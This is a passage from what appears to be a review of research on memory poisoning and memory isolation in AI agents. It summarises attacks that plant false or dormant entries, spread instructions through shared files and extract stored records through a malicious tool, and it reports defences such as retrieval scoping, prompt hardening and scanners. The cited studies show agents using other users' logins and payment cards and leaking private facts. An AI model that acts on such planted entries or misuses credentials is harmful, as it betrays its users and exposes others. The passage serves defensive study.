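| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 18.1 | 60.2 | 79.5 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 11.9 | 49.3 | 79.1 |

The other agents usually argued against the claim when the attacker made it directly, but they were much more likely to accept it from a record of past success. In one medical case, an agent recognised which drug was dangerous for a patient with heart disease but still chose the wrong answer because it followed the stored guidance. Answers to the reasoning questions were harder to corrupt, presumably because the agents could work them out again themselves.

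A more selective memory system, G-Memory, lowered the success rate for the full attack to between 22 and 40 per cent. It retrieved the false record less often, and on some questions the record also had less influence on the agents. The malicious agent knew the later question in advance, which gave the attacker an important advantage. Even so, the experiment exposes a weakness in the common rule of using a correct final answer to decide what to share, because a team can solve a task even when some statements made along the way are false.

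### Spread through shared files

Poison can also pass between assistants that have separate memories, because people exchange reports, notes and code that their assistants read and write. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests whether sharing files in this way is enough to spread it. In the study, an assistant reads a file containing a planted instruction and stores the instruction in its memory. It then includes the instruction in a new file, which another person's assistant reads and remembers.

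The researchers simulated 36 groups of three to twelve people, in which each person had an assistant running on OpenClaw, the open-source agent used in earlier experiments. They poisoned one file in each group at the start. On average, the attacker's content reached the memories of 38 per cent of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 47 per cent on Kimi K2.6, 85 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B and 98 per cent on DeepSeek V4-Pro. In groups of 30 assistants with three poisoned files, it reached 60 to 80 per cent on GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the longest chains, the content passed through eight assistants.

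Assistants that read a poisoned file usually remembered its content (69 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model). The spread was limited mainly by how often an unaffected assistant came across such a file, which happened in 18 to 55 per cent of reads. A few widely shared files therefore caused many of the infections. In one large simulation on DeepSeek V4-Pro, a single file caused 22 of the 30 infections and was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end such an outbreak, because the assistant can pick up the instruction again from the next poisoned file it reads.

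The main version of the attack also needed an outside service, run by the attacker, that restored the instruction's original wording each time an assistant passed it on. Without that service, the instruction tended to degrade as assistants summarised and reworded it. A company that stops its assistants from sending files to unapproved addresses would block this version. Developing the attack for GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant model, took more than 4,000 trial jobs. The results come from simulations in which OpenClaw did not screen what entered memory, so they show that this kind of spread is possible, not that it is happening.

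### Whose login is it?

Mixing up users is especially serious when a store contains passwords. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied this in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, again without an attacker. Their point is that finding someone else's login in memory isn't yet harm. The agent must also use it, and something in the other person's account must change as a result:

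$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{loaded}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{loaded}) \times P(\text{account changed} \mid \text{used})$$

In one experiment, a single store held 763 past logins from all the users. For 84.7 per cent of the apps a task required, the five retrieved notes included another user's login, but agents rarely used it. DeepSeek Flash never used another user's login in 60 runs when the notes described past sessions. When the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user, DeepSeek Flash used another user's login in 3 of 60 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30.

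Results were very different in a stress test that replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's valid login, under a heading that presented it as the user's record. Each of the seven models tested, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. The other person's account changed in 4 to 15 of those runs, depending on the model. In one run, DeepSeek used someone else's saved card to buy the earbuds its user had asked for, and it passed every test of whether it had completed the task. Adding the user's own login beside the wrong one reduced misuse from 31 runs to 1 on DeepSeek and from 31 to 0 on Sonnet.

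In notes written as short accounts of past sessions, naming the login's owner within the sentence reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. Such notes led to less misuse than bare records even without the owner's name. Naming the owner also worked when the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents weren't simply matching names to usernames. A label at the end of a bare record was less reliable, reducing misuse from 28 runs to none on Grok 4.7 but only from 31 to 28 on Sonnet.

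The owner's name helps only if it is correct. When notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs with one wording and 32 with another, and Sonnet did so in 19 and 30. An attacker who could write the owner's name could therefore exploit this protection. So and colleagues recommend taking the owner from the authenticated session (the account logged in when the system wrote the note) and treating the wording as an addition to access control.

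### What sharing gains if preferences stay private

The case for sharing is stronger when the system shares only what is likely to suit other people. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ShareMem, which divides memory into experiences and preferences. An experience describes how to do a task and which preferences to check. For instance, a shared coding procedure might tell the agent to look up its user's naming convention, but would leave out the contributor's own convention. Each agent first condenses what it has learned from its own user, and a second step merges the accepted changes into the shared pool. Each user's preferences are stored separately, and the software lets the agent search only those of the person it is serving.

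Hu and colleagues compared this with agents that could use only their own user's experiences and preferences. They ran four models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Gain from sharing, in points |
|---|---|---:|
| Mind2Web | Correct steps on websites | 2.35 to 4.10 |
| VitaBench 2.0 | Personalised tasks completed, such as deliveries and travel | 1.25 to 2.46 |
| MemoryCode | Following a user's coding rules, scored from 0 to 100 | 0.16 to 2.91 |

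The gains from sharing are modest but appear on every model, and they depend on how much relevant experience the user's own agent already has. In the main Mind2Web test, no user had earlier experience of the website in question, and the gain on Qwen 3.6-27B was 4.10 points. It fell to 1.30 points when the same experience was redistributed so that users had some for the website in about half the tasks, and disappeared (−0.13) when they had some in nearly all of them. A company whose employees do different work on the same systems therefore has more to gain from sharing than someone who repeats familiar tasks.

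When agents could also see other users' preferences, labelled with their owners and marked as hints only, they performed worse on average than with ShareMem. This was true of all four models on both benchmarks that include preferences. Agents sometimes applied another person's preference despite the label and an explicit instruction not to. On each benchmark, a model acting as judge confirmed this in about 3.4 per cent of the failed tasks where other users' preferences were in the context, though the figure reached 10.7 per cent for Gemma 4-26B on coding. Keeping other users' preferences out of the context evidently reduces confusion between users more reliably than labelling them.

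ShareMem's separation addresses many of the honest mistakes that Yang, Li and colleagues found, but Hu and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker. It shares mostly procedures, which Dash and colleagues consider the most dangerous target for poisoning. ShareMem is also sensitive to bad material that nobody planted. When Hu and colleagues built the experiences from agents' own attempts, including failed ones, instead of human demonstrations, performance on Mind2Web fell by 5.9 points with ShareMem and 1.5 points with local memory, leaving sharing only 0.3 points ahead.

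## How much does a separate memory for each user prevent?

A separate memory for each user would have prevented the MINJA attack and the mix-ups between coworkers that Yang, Li and colleagues measured, since both need a shared memory. Isolation also confines most of the damage from a poisoned entry to one person. But it doesn't stop an assistant from saving something false that its own user showed it, and it can fail if even one part of the software doesn't apply it.

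### The retrieval rule and three ways to enforce it

Lin and colleagues state the requirement formally. Each entry $m$ in the store $M$ has a list of people who may currently read it, $\text{scope}(m)$. When a requester $p$ sends a query $q$, the retriever $R$ may return only entries that list $p$ as a reader:

$$R(q, p, M) \subseteq \{\, m \in M : p \in \text{scope}(m) \,\}$$

For a private memory, the list of permitted readers contains only the owner. The rule only restricts what retrieval may return, so a broken retriever that never returned anything would satisfy it. Lin and colleagues therefore also want developers to show that the assistant does better with memory than without it on tasks that need memory. The rule also doesn't test whether an entry is true. If Ben's assistant has stored a false preference about Ben, the rule allows that entry to be retrieved for him because he is a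 permitted reader.

The most direct way to enforce the rule is to give every user a physically separate store, so that a search run for Ben never reads Ana's entries. The developer then has to run and update many stores.

A system can instead keep one store, mark every entry with its owner, and filter by owner before each search, which takes fewer resources than a separate store for each user. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that connect models to tools, Amazon's guidance recommends either separate indexes or this kind of filter. *AIM* (2026), a design for memory shared between users and agents, builds the filter into the index, so a search can't reach another user's private entries. If the system wrongly classifies a private entry as shared, other users can still reach it.

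The software can also search everyone's entries together and then check who owns the results. If the search returns the five best matches and four belong to other people, Ben gets one memory, even if he has other relevant ones further down the list. The other people's entries also leave the database before the check, so any step in between can leak them. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a post on a software blog, argues for this reason that the database itself should enforce the separation.

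MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues, compared all three approaches on invented users. In Lin and colleagues' summary, the leaks occurred when searches of a pooled store returned another user's entries, and each of the three checks could block them. A late check can therefore work, but according to the blog, developers can easily write code that bypasses it.

### When one path skips the check

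Suppose Ana and Ben work for the same company. Ana's entry, number 41, records that she is looking for another job. Ben's entry, number 42, records that he likes short answers. When Ben asks a question, the search covers only entry 42. But a second function, which fetches an entry by its number so that a user can edit it, checks only that the requester works for the company. If Ben requests entry 41, he learns that Ana is looking for another job. If the same function lets him save changes, he can also poison her memory.

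*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found a fault in a real memory service that let agents read memories they should not have been able to. The service groups agents into fleets, and only agents with a trust level of at least 2 should be able to read another fleet's memories. But the function that fetches a memory by its ID checked only that the agent and the memory belonged to the same customer. The software had correctly identified the agent, but this function ignored the result, so an agent at level 1 could read another fleet's memory if it knew the ID. The developers fixed the fault on 31 May 2026, and none of 36 repeat attempts succeeded.

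*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, guards against the same mistake on its review screen. Approving, rejecting or merging an entry requires both the entry's ID and the ID of the agent that owns it. Every mismatch produces the same error message, so an attacker can't learn from it which ID was wrong. But everyone who operates the review screen shares one access token, so the check separates agents but not their human operators.

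Caches can also expose one user's memories to another. Some services save answers and reuse them for similar questions, which is cheaper than running the model again. If a saved answer drew on Ana's memories and Ben asks nearly the same question, he may receive her answer without any search of the memory store. tianpan.co recommends including the customer's identity in every cache key.

Even a perfect filter fails if the software gets $p$ wrong. OSV's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes this failure in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI into Java programs. Its chat memory used a default conversation ID unless the developer set another, which could expose one user's data to others. The entry lists the flaw's severity as 7.5 out of 10. Separate folders can also fail. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2943*, a program built file locations from agents' IDs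 without checking them, so a crafted ID could lead outside the agent's own folder.

Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, ran into the identity problem while building a memory for several cooperating agents. When their software used an agent's ID in place of the user's, simultaneous runs mixed up different users' memories. They moved identification into the central software that builds every prompt, but it still uses the agent's ID if it finds no better identifier. It also treats any memory with a missing or malformed sharing setting as private. With every memory set to private, none was exposed to the wrong agent in 450 trials. Lum and Zhang note that this guarantee depends on correct identification and covers who can see a memory, not whether anyone has tampered with it.

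### Where ChatGPT, Claude and Mem0 draw the boundary

*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0 all tie each user's long-term memory to a unique identifier that other users can't use to access that memory. In *Preventing Context Leaks When Multiple Agents Share a User Thread*, which is promotional material and not a test, Mem0 calls its version entity-scoped memory and promises that agents retrieve only what they are allowed to see for a particular user or conversation thread.

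Users with separate memories may still share other parts of a service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes one case, found by the security company Check Point. ChatGPT ran each account's code in an isolated container, but the containers fetched software through one internal service, where any of them could leave notes that the others could read. An attacker who got a victim's ChatGPT to check those notes could pass it instructions and collect the results. In Check Point's demonstration, this exposed data from the victim's connected Gmail account. OpenAI has fixed the flaw. Stricter filtering of memories would not have stopped the attack, because it didn't need to break into the memory store.

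Teams need several boundaries, because a colleague may be entitled to see a project's procedures but not its members' personal preferences. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) proposes namespaces, which are labelled compartments for a user, team, project, code repository or task. By default, a session searches only its current namespace. Users could keep a preference private or share it with a project, and an organisation could publish a rule to a team without exposing unrelated memories.

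*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a shared workspace in which owners control everything, stewards can edit the content and task specifications, and viewers can load the workspace and add their own data without changing the original. The workspace stores settings, generated code and version history, but never conversations, which keeps many personal remarks out of the shared memory. Viewers can't poison the original, but a steward can, and everyone who then loads the workspace would receive the poisoned content.

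### Poison that arrives inside the boundary

Giving each user a separate memory doesn't stop an attacker who can get the victim's own assistant to write the poisoned entry. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one crafted e-mail plants an instruction that stays inactive until the user discusses a sensitive subject such as money. The travel assistant in Unit 42's demonstration also kept a separate memory for each user. In both cases, the poisoned entry belongs to the victim, so retrieving it for them doesn't break the retrieval rule.

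A memory can also go wrong through ordinary use. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes a long conversation between a user and OpenClaw, an agent running on the model MiniMax M2.7. The user never makes a harmful request, but routine-looking exchanges gradually teach the agent to act first and accept corrections afterwards, ask for fewer confirmations, and do more on its own initiative. At the eighth turn, the user asks the agent to write down its current defaults, and it saves them in its memory file. Later sessions can then start with the looser habits. This is one example, and the user asked for the note, so it doesn't show how often such drift happens unprompted. Judging each message separately would still have missed the drift, because it came from the whole sequence.

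*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how biased memories affect an agent's use of tools. Some decline could come merely from having extra text in the prompt, so the researchers ran the same tests with neutral memories and subtracted that result:

$$\Delta = r_b - r_n$$

Biased memories degraded tool use more than neutral ones in every model tested when all the memories were in the prompt, and the effect persisted when memory software selected what to store and retrieve. Even a small share of biased memories could produce nearly the full effect, so an assistant can be badly skewed even when its user has hundreds of accurate entries.

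The assistant's replies can also reinforce its profile of the user. Lin and colleagues cite simulations by Kaneko and colleagues in which agents repeated or presupposed personal details, and the replies this drew out strengthened the stored profile. Suppressing such remarks weakened this feedback loop and kept much of the gain in response quality.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less precise. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 recorded incidents and attributes 56, about 8 per cent, to behaviour that drifted over repeated interactions. Of these, 43 involved agents with less autonomy, and the usual cause was something the agent had retained from earlier exchanges. In one case, customers of an office vending business run by Claude repeatedly talked it into price cuts and free goods over three weeks, until the business went broke. The paper covers only incidents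 that someone noticed and recorded, so the 8 per cent does not estimate how often assistants drift.

### Private memories can leave through tools

Isolation controls which memories an assistant reads, but not where it sends them afterwards. Gao and colleagues point out that agents routinely put details from memory into requests to outside tools. For instance, a request to book a medical appointment may include a health condition that the user didn't mention in the current conversation.

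The researchers then tested what a malicious tool could collect deliberately. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a tool that users' agents adopt, and later changes its responses to steer the agent's memory search towards different subjects and get the agent to include what it finds in further requests. The attack can also plant an instruction in the agent's memory so that it continues in later interactions. In simulations with agents running on GPT-5-mini, the attack extracted 80.0 per cent of the victim's stored records when there was no limit on how often the tool could act, and 47.0 per cent when only 20 user requests called the tool.

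These figures apply to agents that search memory automatically as each tool response arrives. An agent that searches only when the user asks would behave differently. The result does show that isolated memory can leak, even though no user ever reads another's store. A leak could expose a lot of personal information. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited five commercial agents in 732 conversations each and found that they stored details about users' health, families and relationships, among other things.

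### Smaller compartments and sessions without memory

Splitting one person's memory into compartments limits how far a poisoned entry can spread. Separate memories for each project should reduce the kind of spread seen in the MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code, but they would not have contained it completely, because the attack also altered commands that ran in every project.

Compartments would help most where search tends to retrieve entries on unrelated subjects, as similarity search did with the action memories that Pulipaka and colleagues planted. A boundary around each project would keep such entries out of other projects' sessions. But agents act on these entries much less often in unrelated tasks, so the boundary would mostly remove the less dangerous exposures. A poisoned entry would still be available within its own project, for the tasks it was written to affect.

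Developers can also divide memory by trust. An assistant could, for example, keep what it learned from web pages in a compartment that sessions with access to payments can't read. Those sessions could still read the user's own payment preferences, but not a stranger's claim about where to send money. This depends on the assistant recording correctly where each entry came from, and it also blocks information from web pages that the payment task needs.

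Compartments also have to stay separate when the system maintains its memory. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* says the same boundaries must apply to consolidation, publication, deletion and audit as well as to search. If a background process merges notes from two projects into one summary, a poisoned note from either project can reach the other through that summary.

The smallest compartment is a session with memory off, which neither reads old entries nor adds new ones. This suits a task such as examining an unfamiliar document. Poison already in the store stays there and returns in the next ordinary session. An agent that can write files may also pass information on through them. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment by Das, Tay and colleagues in which the agents' starting instructions gave them harmful goals. When the researchers disabled the agents' memory, some agents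 passed the goals to later ones through shared files.

### Why the model should not decide who sees what

A developer could instruct the model to be discreet instead of setting formal boundaries. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested this on 265 invented workplace scenarios. To schedule a meeting, for example, an agent may need to know that an employee is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Every task had a solution that revealed nothing improper.

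In one set-up, each user had a separate agent that started with only that user's information. The agents could message one another, and all had strong instructions to protect privacy. The results without long-term memory, in per cent, were:

| Model | Hidden facts that reached the wrong user | Tasks completed correctly | Runs with a leak or a missing fact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.6 | 39.3 | 100.0 |
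| Kimi K3 | 15.2 | 57.8 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.1 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 16.0 | 51.9 | 94.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.9 | 58.9 | 86.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.2 | 71.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.4 | 59.3 | 86.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.1 | 41.9 | 79.6 |

In the first column, a fact counts as leaked if it reached the wrong user in any of three runs. Even the best model revealed about one hidden fact in ten. Separating the data helped, but the agents could still reveal it in their messages.

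Gupta and colleagues gave each GPT-5.6 Sol agent a private memory store and access to a shared one, so the model had to choose where to save each fact. With memory, the agents gathered 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points more of the information they needed. But the share of hidden facts exposed to the wrong user rose from 14.9–28.0 per cent to 35.6–50.0 per cent, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. The agents sent fewer messages and leaked less through them because they read from memory instead.

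GPT-5.6 Sol rarely made obvious mistakes. In tests with a single agent, it used only 0.2 per cent of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7 per cent of private details attached to useful facts and 42.9 per cent of facts that looked relevant but should not have influenced the decision. People find some of these judgments hard too. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels for who may see a fact 80.6 per cent of the time. The right answer can also depend on the person, since one may consider private what another is happy to share. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) takes its privacy labels from individual survey responses.

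*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) uses an example from a research group to explain why shared memory can leak private information. An agent learns one scientist's preferred methods and saves them in a shared guide because they improve its work. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent's answer reveals the scientist's unpublished research. The agent saved whatever helped with the task and had no instructions about what was safe to share.

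PiSAs did not test how much it would help to have software enforce each entry's list of readers in a shared store. But a retriever that follows these lists withholds an entry from anyone not on its list, however persuasive or relevant the entry looks. The model's judgment then matters only when the system assigns the readers, and making entries private by default makes mistakes at that stage less harmful.

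### Access control and changing roles

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which applies fixed rules to what an agent does as well as what it reads. Developers label every agent, tool and database with security attributes. SEAgent tracks how information flows between them and applies the rules to block an action, allow it or ask the user. No attack in the benchmarks succeeded against SEAgent, and it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

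That result assumes the tools come from a trusted supplier, so it doesn't cover the malicious tool studied by Gao and colleagues. SEAgent's labels also apply to a whole database, so they probably can't distinguish one poisoned memory from the true ones stored beside it. The labels are static, so someone has to update them when an employee changes jobs.

*AIM* describes Collaborative Memory, a 2025 design by Rezazadeh and colleagues, as having private and shared stores and a graph that records which users and agents have permission to work together. The graph can change over time, so an administrator can withdraw a permission without rebuilding the memory.

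Withdrawing access to an original record isn't enough if the system has already used it to write something else. A cautious rule is that only people who may read all the sources of a derived entry may read the entry itself. For an entry $s$ derived from $m_1, \dots, m_n$, this means

$$\text{scope}(s) \subseteq \bigcap_{i=1}^{n} \text{scope}(m_i)$$

*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) tested a similar idea on company databases, where agents store query results for reuse. With an ordinary shared memory, 18.8 per cent of retrievals in one test database and 25.5 per cent in another gave a department results based on sensitive data it had no right to query. Checking the source data's permissions reduced this to zero by design. It also led to about 13 extra database queries per 100 requests, because departments could reuse fewer stored results.

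Lin and colleagues propose testing how an assistant responds when a project collaborator keeps access to a restricted setting, loses it, or loses it and later regains it. After the loss, the assistant should leave the setting out of its next handover note, but an outdated policy in memory may lead it to include the setting. After access is restored, the assistant may wrongly keep refusing because it remembers the earlier refusal. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark with 91 multi-person scenarios, found a consistent tension between being useful, respecting access rights and forgetting on request.

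None of these designs has a rule for entries that a former colleague wrote while authorised. The retrieval rule lists who may read an entry, so a false note stays available to the whole team after the person who planted it has left.

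## Can automatic checks recognise a poisoned memory?

A false entry in the victim's own memory doesn't break any access rule, and isolation doesn't check whether the entry is true. Software can try to check this at three points, which *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) calls write time (before the system stores anything), read time (when it loads a memory) and act time (just before the agent acts on the memory).

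Different evidence is available at each point. In the Madeira example, a check at write time can use the blog post to establish that the supposed preference came from a stranger, but nobody yet knows that the user will go to Lisbon. At read time the request is known, but the blog post is usually no longer available. At act time the software can inspect the booking, which is the clearest evidence of harm, but this check is also the last chance to prevent it.

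### Telling the model what not to save

The simplest write-time check is a warning in the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions on assistants that save their own memories:

- Simple hardening adds rules against saving memories because outside content asks for it.
- Optimised hardening uses a program called GEPA to rewrite those rules repeatedly in response to attacks that get past them.
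- Spotlighting puts markers around outside content and tells the model not to form memories from anything inside them.
- The fourth version combines simple hardening with spotlighting.

They tried the original attack against each defence, then a version adapted to it. The table gives injection rates for false memories about the user, in per cent, with the original attack first and the adapted one second:

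| Model | No defence | Simple hardening | Optimised hardening | Spotlighting | Hardening and spotlighting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 → 93.2 | 0.0 → 2.6 | 69.6 → 84.0 | 16.0 → 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 → 90.4 | 1.2 → 15.2 | 4.6 → 4.8 | 1.8 → 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 → 6.6 | 0 for both | 0 for both | 0 for both |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0 for both | 0 for both | 0 for both | 0.0 → 0.2 |
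| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 → 98.8 | 6.2 → 64.6 | 4.8 → 3.2 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 → 96.6 | 0.4 → 25.2 | 78.8 → 67.4 | 68.2 → 56.4 |

Adapting the attack weakened optimised hardening, which had looked like the best defence. The injection rate rose from 6.2 to 64.6 per cent on Kimi K2.6 and from 0.4 to 25.2 per cent on DeepSeek V4-Pro (the paper's text gives 21.8). For memories meant to change an agent's actions, Kimi's rate under the same defence rose from 2.5 to 37.5 per cent, while no other model exceeded 7 per cent.

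Which of the four defences works best depends on the model. Against the adapted attack, spotlighting protected Kimi well but did little for GPT-5.4, and optimised hardening did the reverse. A developer who chose the best defence for each model would face an injection rate of at most 3 per cent on five models and about 25 per cent on DeepSeek. That is a large improvement from a few paragraphs of text, but the developer would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed. A more persistent attacker could probably do better than the adapted attack, since it sometimes did worse than the original, as with simple hardening on Sonnet.

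With either kind of hardening, the assistants still saved what users directly asked them to remember. Pulipaka and colleagues don't say whether the assistants still saved useful details from documents, such as a flight time in a booking confirmation.

### Scanning what the assistant reads

A scanner is a second model, separate from the assistant, that reads each document before the assistant does and tries to find and remove any passage aimed at the assistant's memory. The best scanner that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, built on Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the planted passage.

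They also trained activation probes, small classifiers that work on the numbers a model computes while it reads. With as few as 125 training documents, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.95. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which developers don't have when they rent a model from another company. Probes also did worse when transferred from one model to another. They scored 0.48 to 0.54 with one simple way of aligning the two models' activations, and 0.74 to 0.85 with a better one.

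A scanner with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because poisoned documents are presumably rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 is poisoned, and a scanner catches 95 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every poisoned document it catches. Automatic deletion would mostly remove clean documents, and a person asked to confirm each alarm would soon start dismissing them.

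A more basic weakness of scanners that look for commands is that they can miss false facts and polite requests. Torres, Shrestha and Misra tested two prompt-injection detectors in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), using e-mails designed to poison an office assistant's memory. DataFilter, a model trained for the task, caught none of them. PromptArmor, which uses a general-purpose model, caught 85 per cent of the e-mails that gave orders but only 6 per cent of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. An e-mail falsely saying that a colleague has a new address reads the same as one reporting a real change.

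### Scoring a candidate entry

Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry that evaluates each candidate memory instead of searching for commands. In its middle setting, a language model gives the candidate four scores between 0 and 1. They cover how trustworthy its origin is ($o$), how reliable the information seems ($r$), how useful it will be ($u$), and what type of entry it is ($t$, which runs from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction). Ordinary code then calculates a usefulness score $U$ and a vulnerability score $V$:

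$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad V = t\,(1 - o)$$

The system stores the entry if $U > 0.4$ and $V < 0.6$. An instruction in an e-mail from an untrusted sender has $t = 1$ and $o = 0.2$, so $V = 0.8$ and the system rejects it.

The formula handles false contact details badly. Contact information has $t = 0.1$, so $V$ can't exceed 0.1 whoever sent it. If the model rates a forged change of address as essential but completely unreliable, $U$ is 0.6 and the system stores it. This probably helps explain why at least 70 per cent of the planted entries in this setting still got through on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

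The strictest setting uses a seven-item checklist. It rejects outright any entry that looks capable of changing the agent's behaviour in a harmful way, and a second model checks whether the entry has manipulated the first. This setting let through an average of 15 per cent of planted entries on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 77 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model.

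AM-Sentry can also screen memories when an agent reads them, using a model to drop entries that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions from untrusted sources. When this screen was combined with the strictest setting, fewer than 12 per cent of attacks succeeded from start to finish on the three stronger models, and about 20 per cent did on Llama. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98 per cent of the planted entries and acted on roughly 60 per cent of those they retrieved. The defence had little effect on ordinary work. For agents using A-MEM, a score for how closely answers matched the reference fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models.

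Torres and colleagues got good results, but they tested AM-Sentry only against attackers who didn't know about it. They chose the weights in the formulas by intuition and used 16 attack scenarios. Optimised hardening on Kimi worked less well once attackers adapted to it, so the 12 per cent figure is weak evidence of how AM-Sentry would perform against an attacker who has studied the checklist.

Forcepoint's proposed risk score works similarly. According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, it would combine several security signals into a risk rating for each memory. Software could then reject a risky memory, quarantine it, ask the user to confirm it, or keep it with a label marking it as untrusted. Having options besides rejection is useful because many memories will be neither clearly safe nor clearly malicious. The article reports no test of how well the score separates safe memories from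 malicious ones.

### When the score measures confidence

A trust score can fail completely, as Sunil and colleagues found with their hospital-records agent. Their defence scores each candidate record from 0 to 1 and lets only high-scoring records into memory. It checks whether the generated code is safe and relevant to the question, and searches for known attack phrases. The design also includes a comparison with the dataset's correct answers, which an agent in a real hospital wouldn't have.

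The defence was tested twice against 101 attack requests, with the same model as both agent and guard in each run. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate records reached the scoring stage. All scored 0.4 or less, and the system rejected every one. This kept the memory free of poison but left it empty, so the agent gained nothing from having it.

With Gemini-2.0-Flash, 151 candidates reached the same stage. The system rejected 69 and stored 82, all with the maximum score of 1.0. Of those 82, 54 were malicious, so about two-thirds of the memory was poison. Adjusting the threshold wouldn't have helped, because the 54 malicious records and the 28 honest ones had identical scores. For the same reason, checking the scores again at retrieval would have removed none of the malicious records.

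Sunil and colleagues describe the result as a confidence filter rather than a security filter. A record that sends the agent to the wrong patient's file can contain safe code that runs correctly and is relevant to the question. If the attacker also supplies a believable reason for the switch, such as a transfer of records, the text contains no evidence against it. The guard was also the same model that the attack had just fooled, so it was likely to accept the explanation again.

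This problem affects any score based on how convincing an entry looks, because the attacker controls the wording and can keep revising it until it resembles an honest entry. Whether the entry is true depends on facts outside the text, such as whether the patient's records really moved or whether the user ever expressed the preference. Sunil and colleagues therefore suggest checking such redirections against a database that the agent can't alter. That works for patient numbers, but no database lists a person's favourite travel company. A score based on where an entry came from would use evidence that is harder to forge.

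### Entries that are harmless one by one

Even a check that judges each entry perfectly can miss an attack spread over several. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One note records that a team has two environments for releasing software, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives the new one's address. None contains an instruction, but an agent that retrieves all three may release the team's software to the attacker's server.

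They built 1,227 test cases at three levels of difficulty and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The first level uses one openly harmful entry, the second uses several entries that are harmful only in combination, and the third uses an entry that stays inactive until a certain kind of task comes up. The table shows how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted, in per cent:

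| Defence | One harmful entry | Harmful in combination | Inactive until triggered | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 62.6 |
| Sunil and colleagues' input check | 14.7 | 31.6 | 39.6 | 30.8 |
| Sunil and colleagues' trust scoring | 8.4 | 29.8 | 37.0 | 27.3 |
| Consistency check at write time | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| Language model as judge at write time | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
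| Retrieval weighted by source reliability | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 52.4 |
| Several checks combined | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 |

Trust scoring did much better here than with Gemini-2.0-Flash on hospital records, so it doesn't always fail as it did there. But every write-time check in the table was weaker against the two harder kinds of attack. The check that new entries are consistent with existing ones stopped nearly all the openly harmful entries, but more than a fifth of the combined attacks still worked.

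Weighting retrieval by source reliability, by contrast, had little effect on single entries but cut combined attacks from 51.7 to 17.0 per cent. A combined attack needs all its pieces in the context at once, so leaving out just one can make it fail. This helps explain why the combination of checks at different points performed best. It barely reduced ordinary accuracy, which went from 94.4 to 93.8 per cent.

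### Comparing memories at retrieval

When an assistant retrieves memories for a request, software can compare each entry with the others. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence based on this comparison. It cites an earlier benchmark in which language models asked to inspect memories one at a time missed 66 per cent of the poisoned ones.

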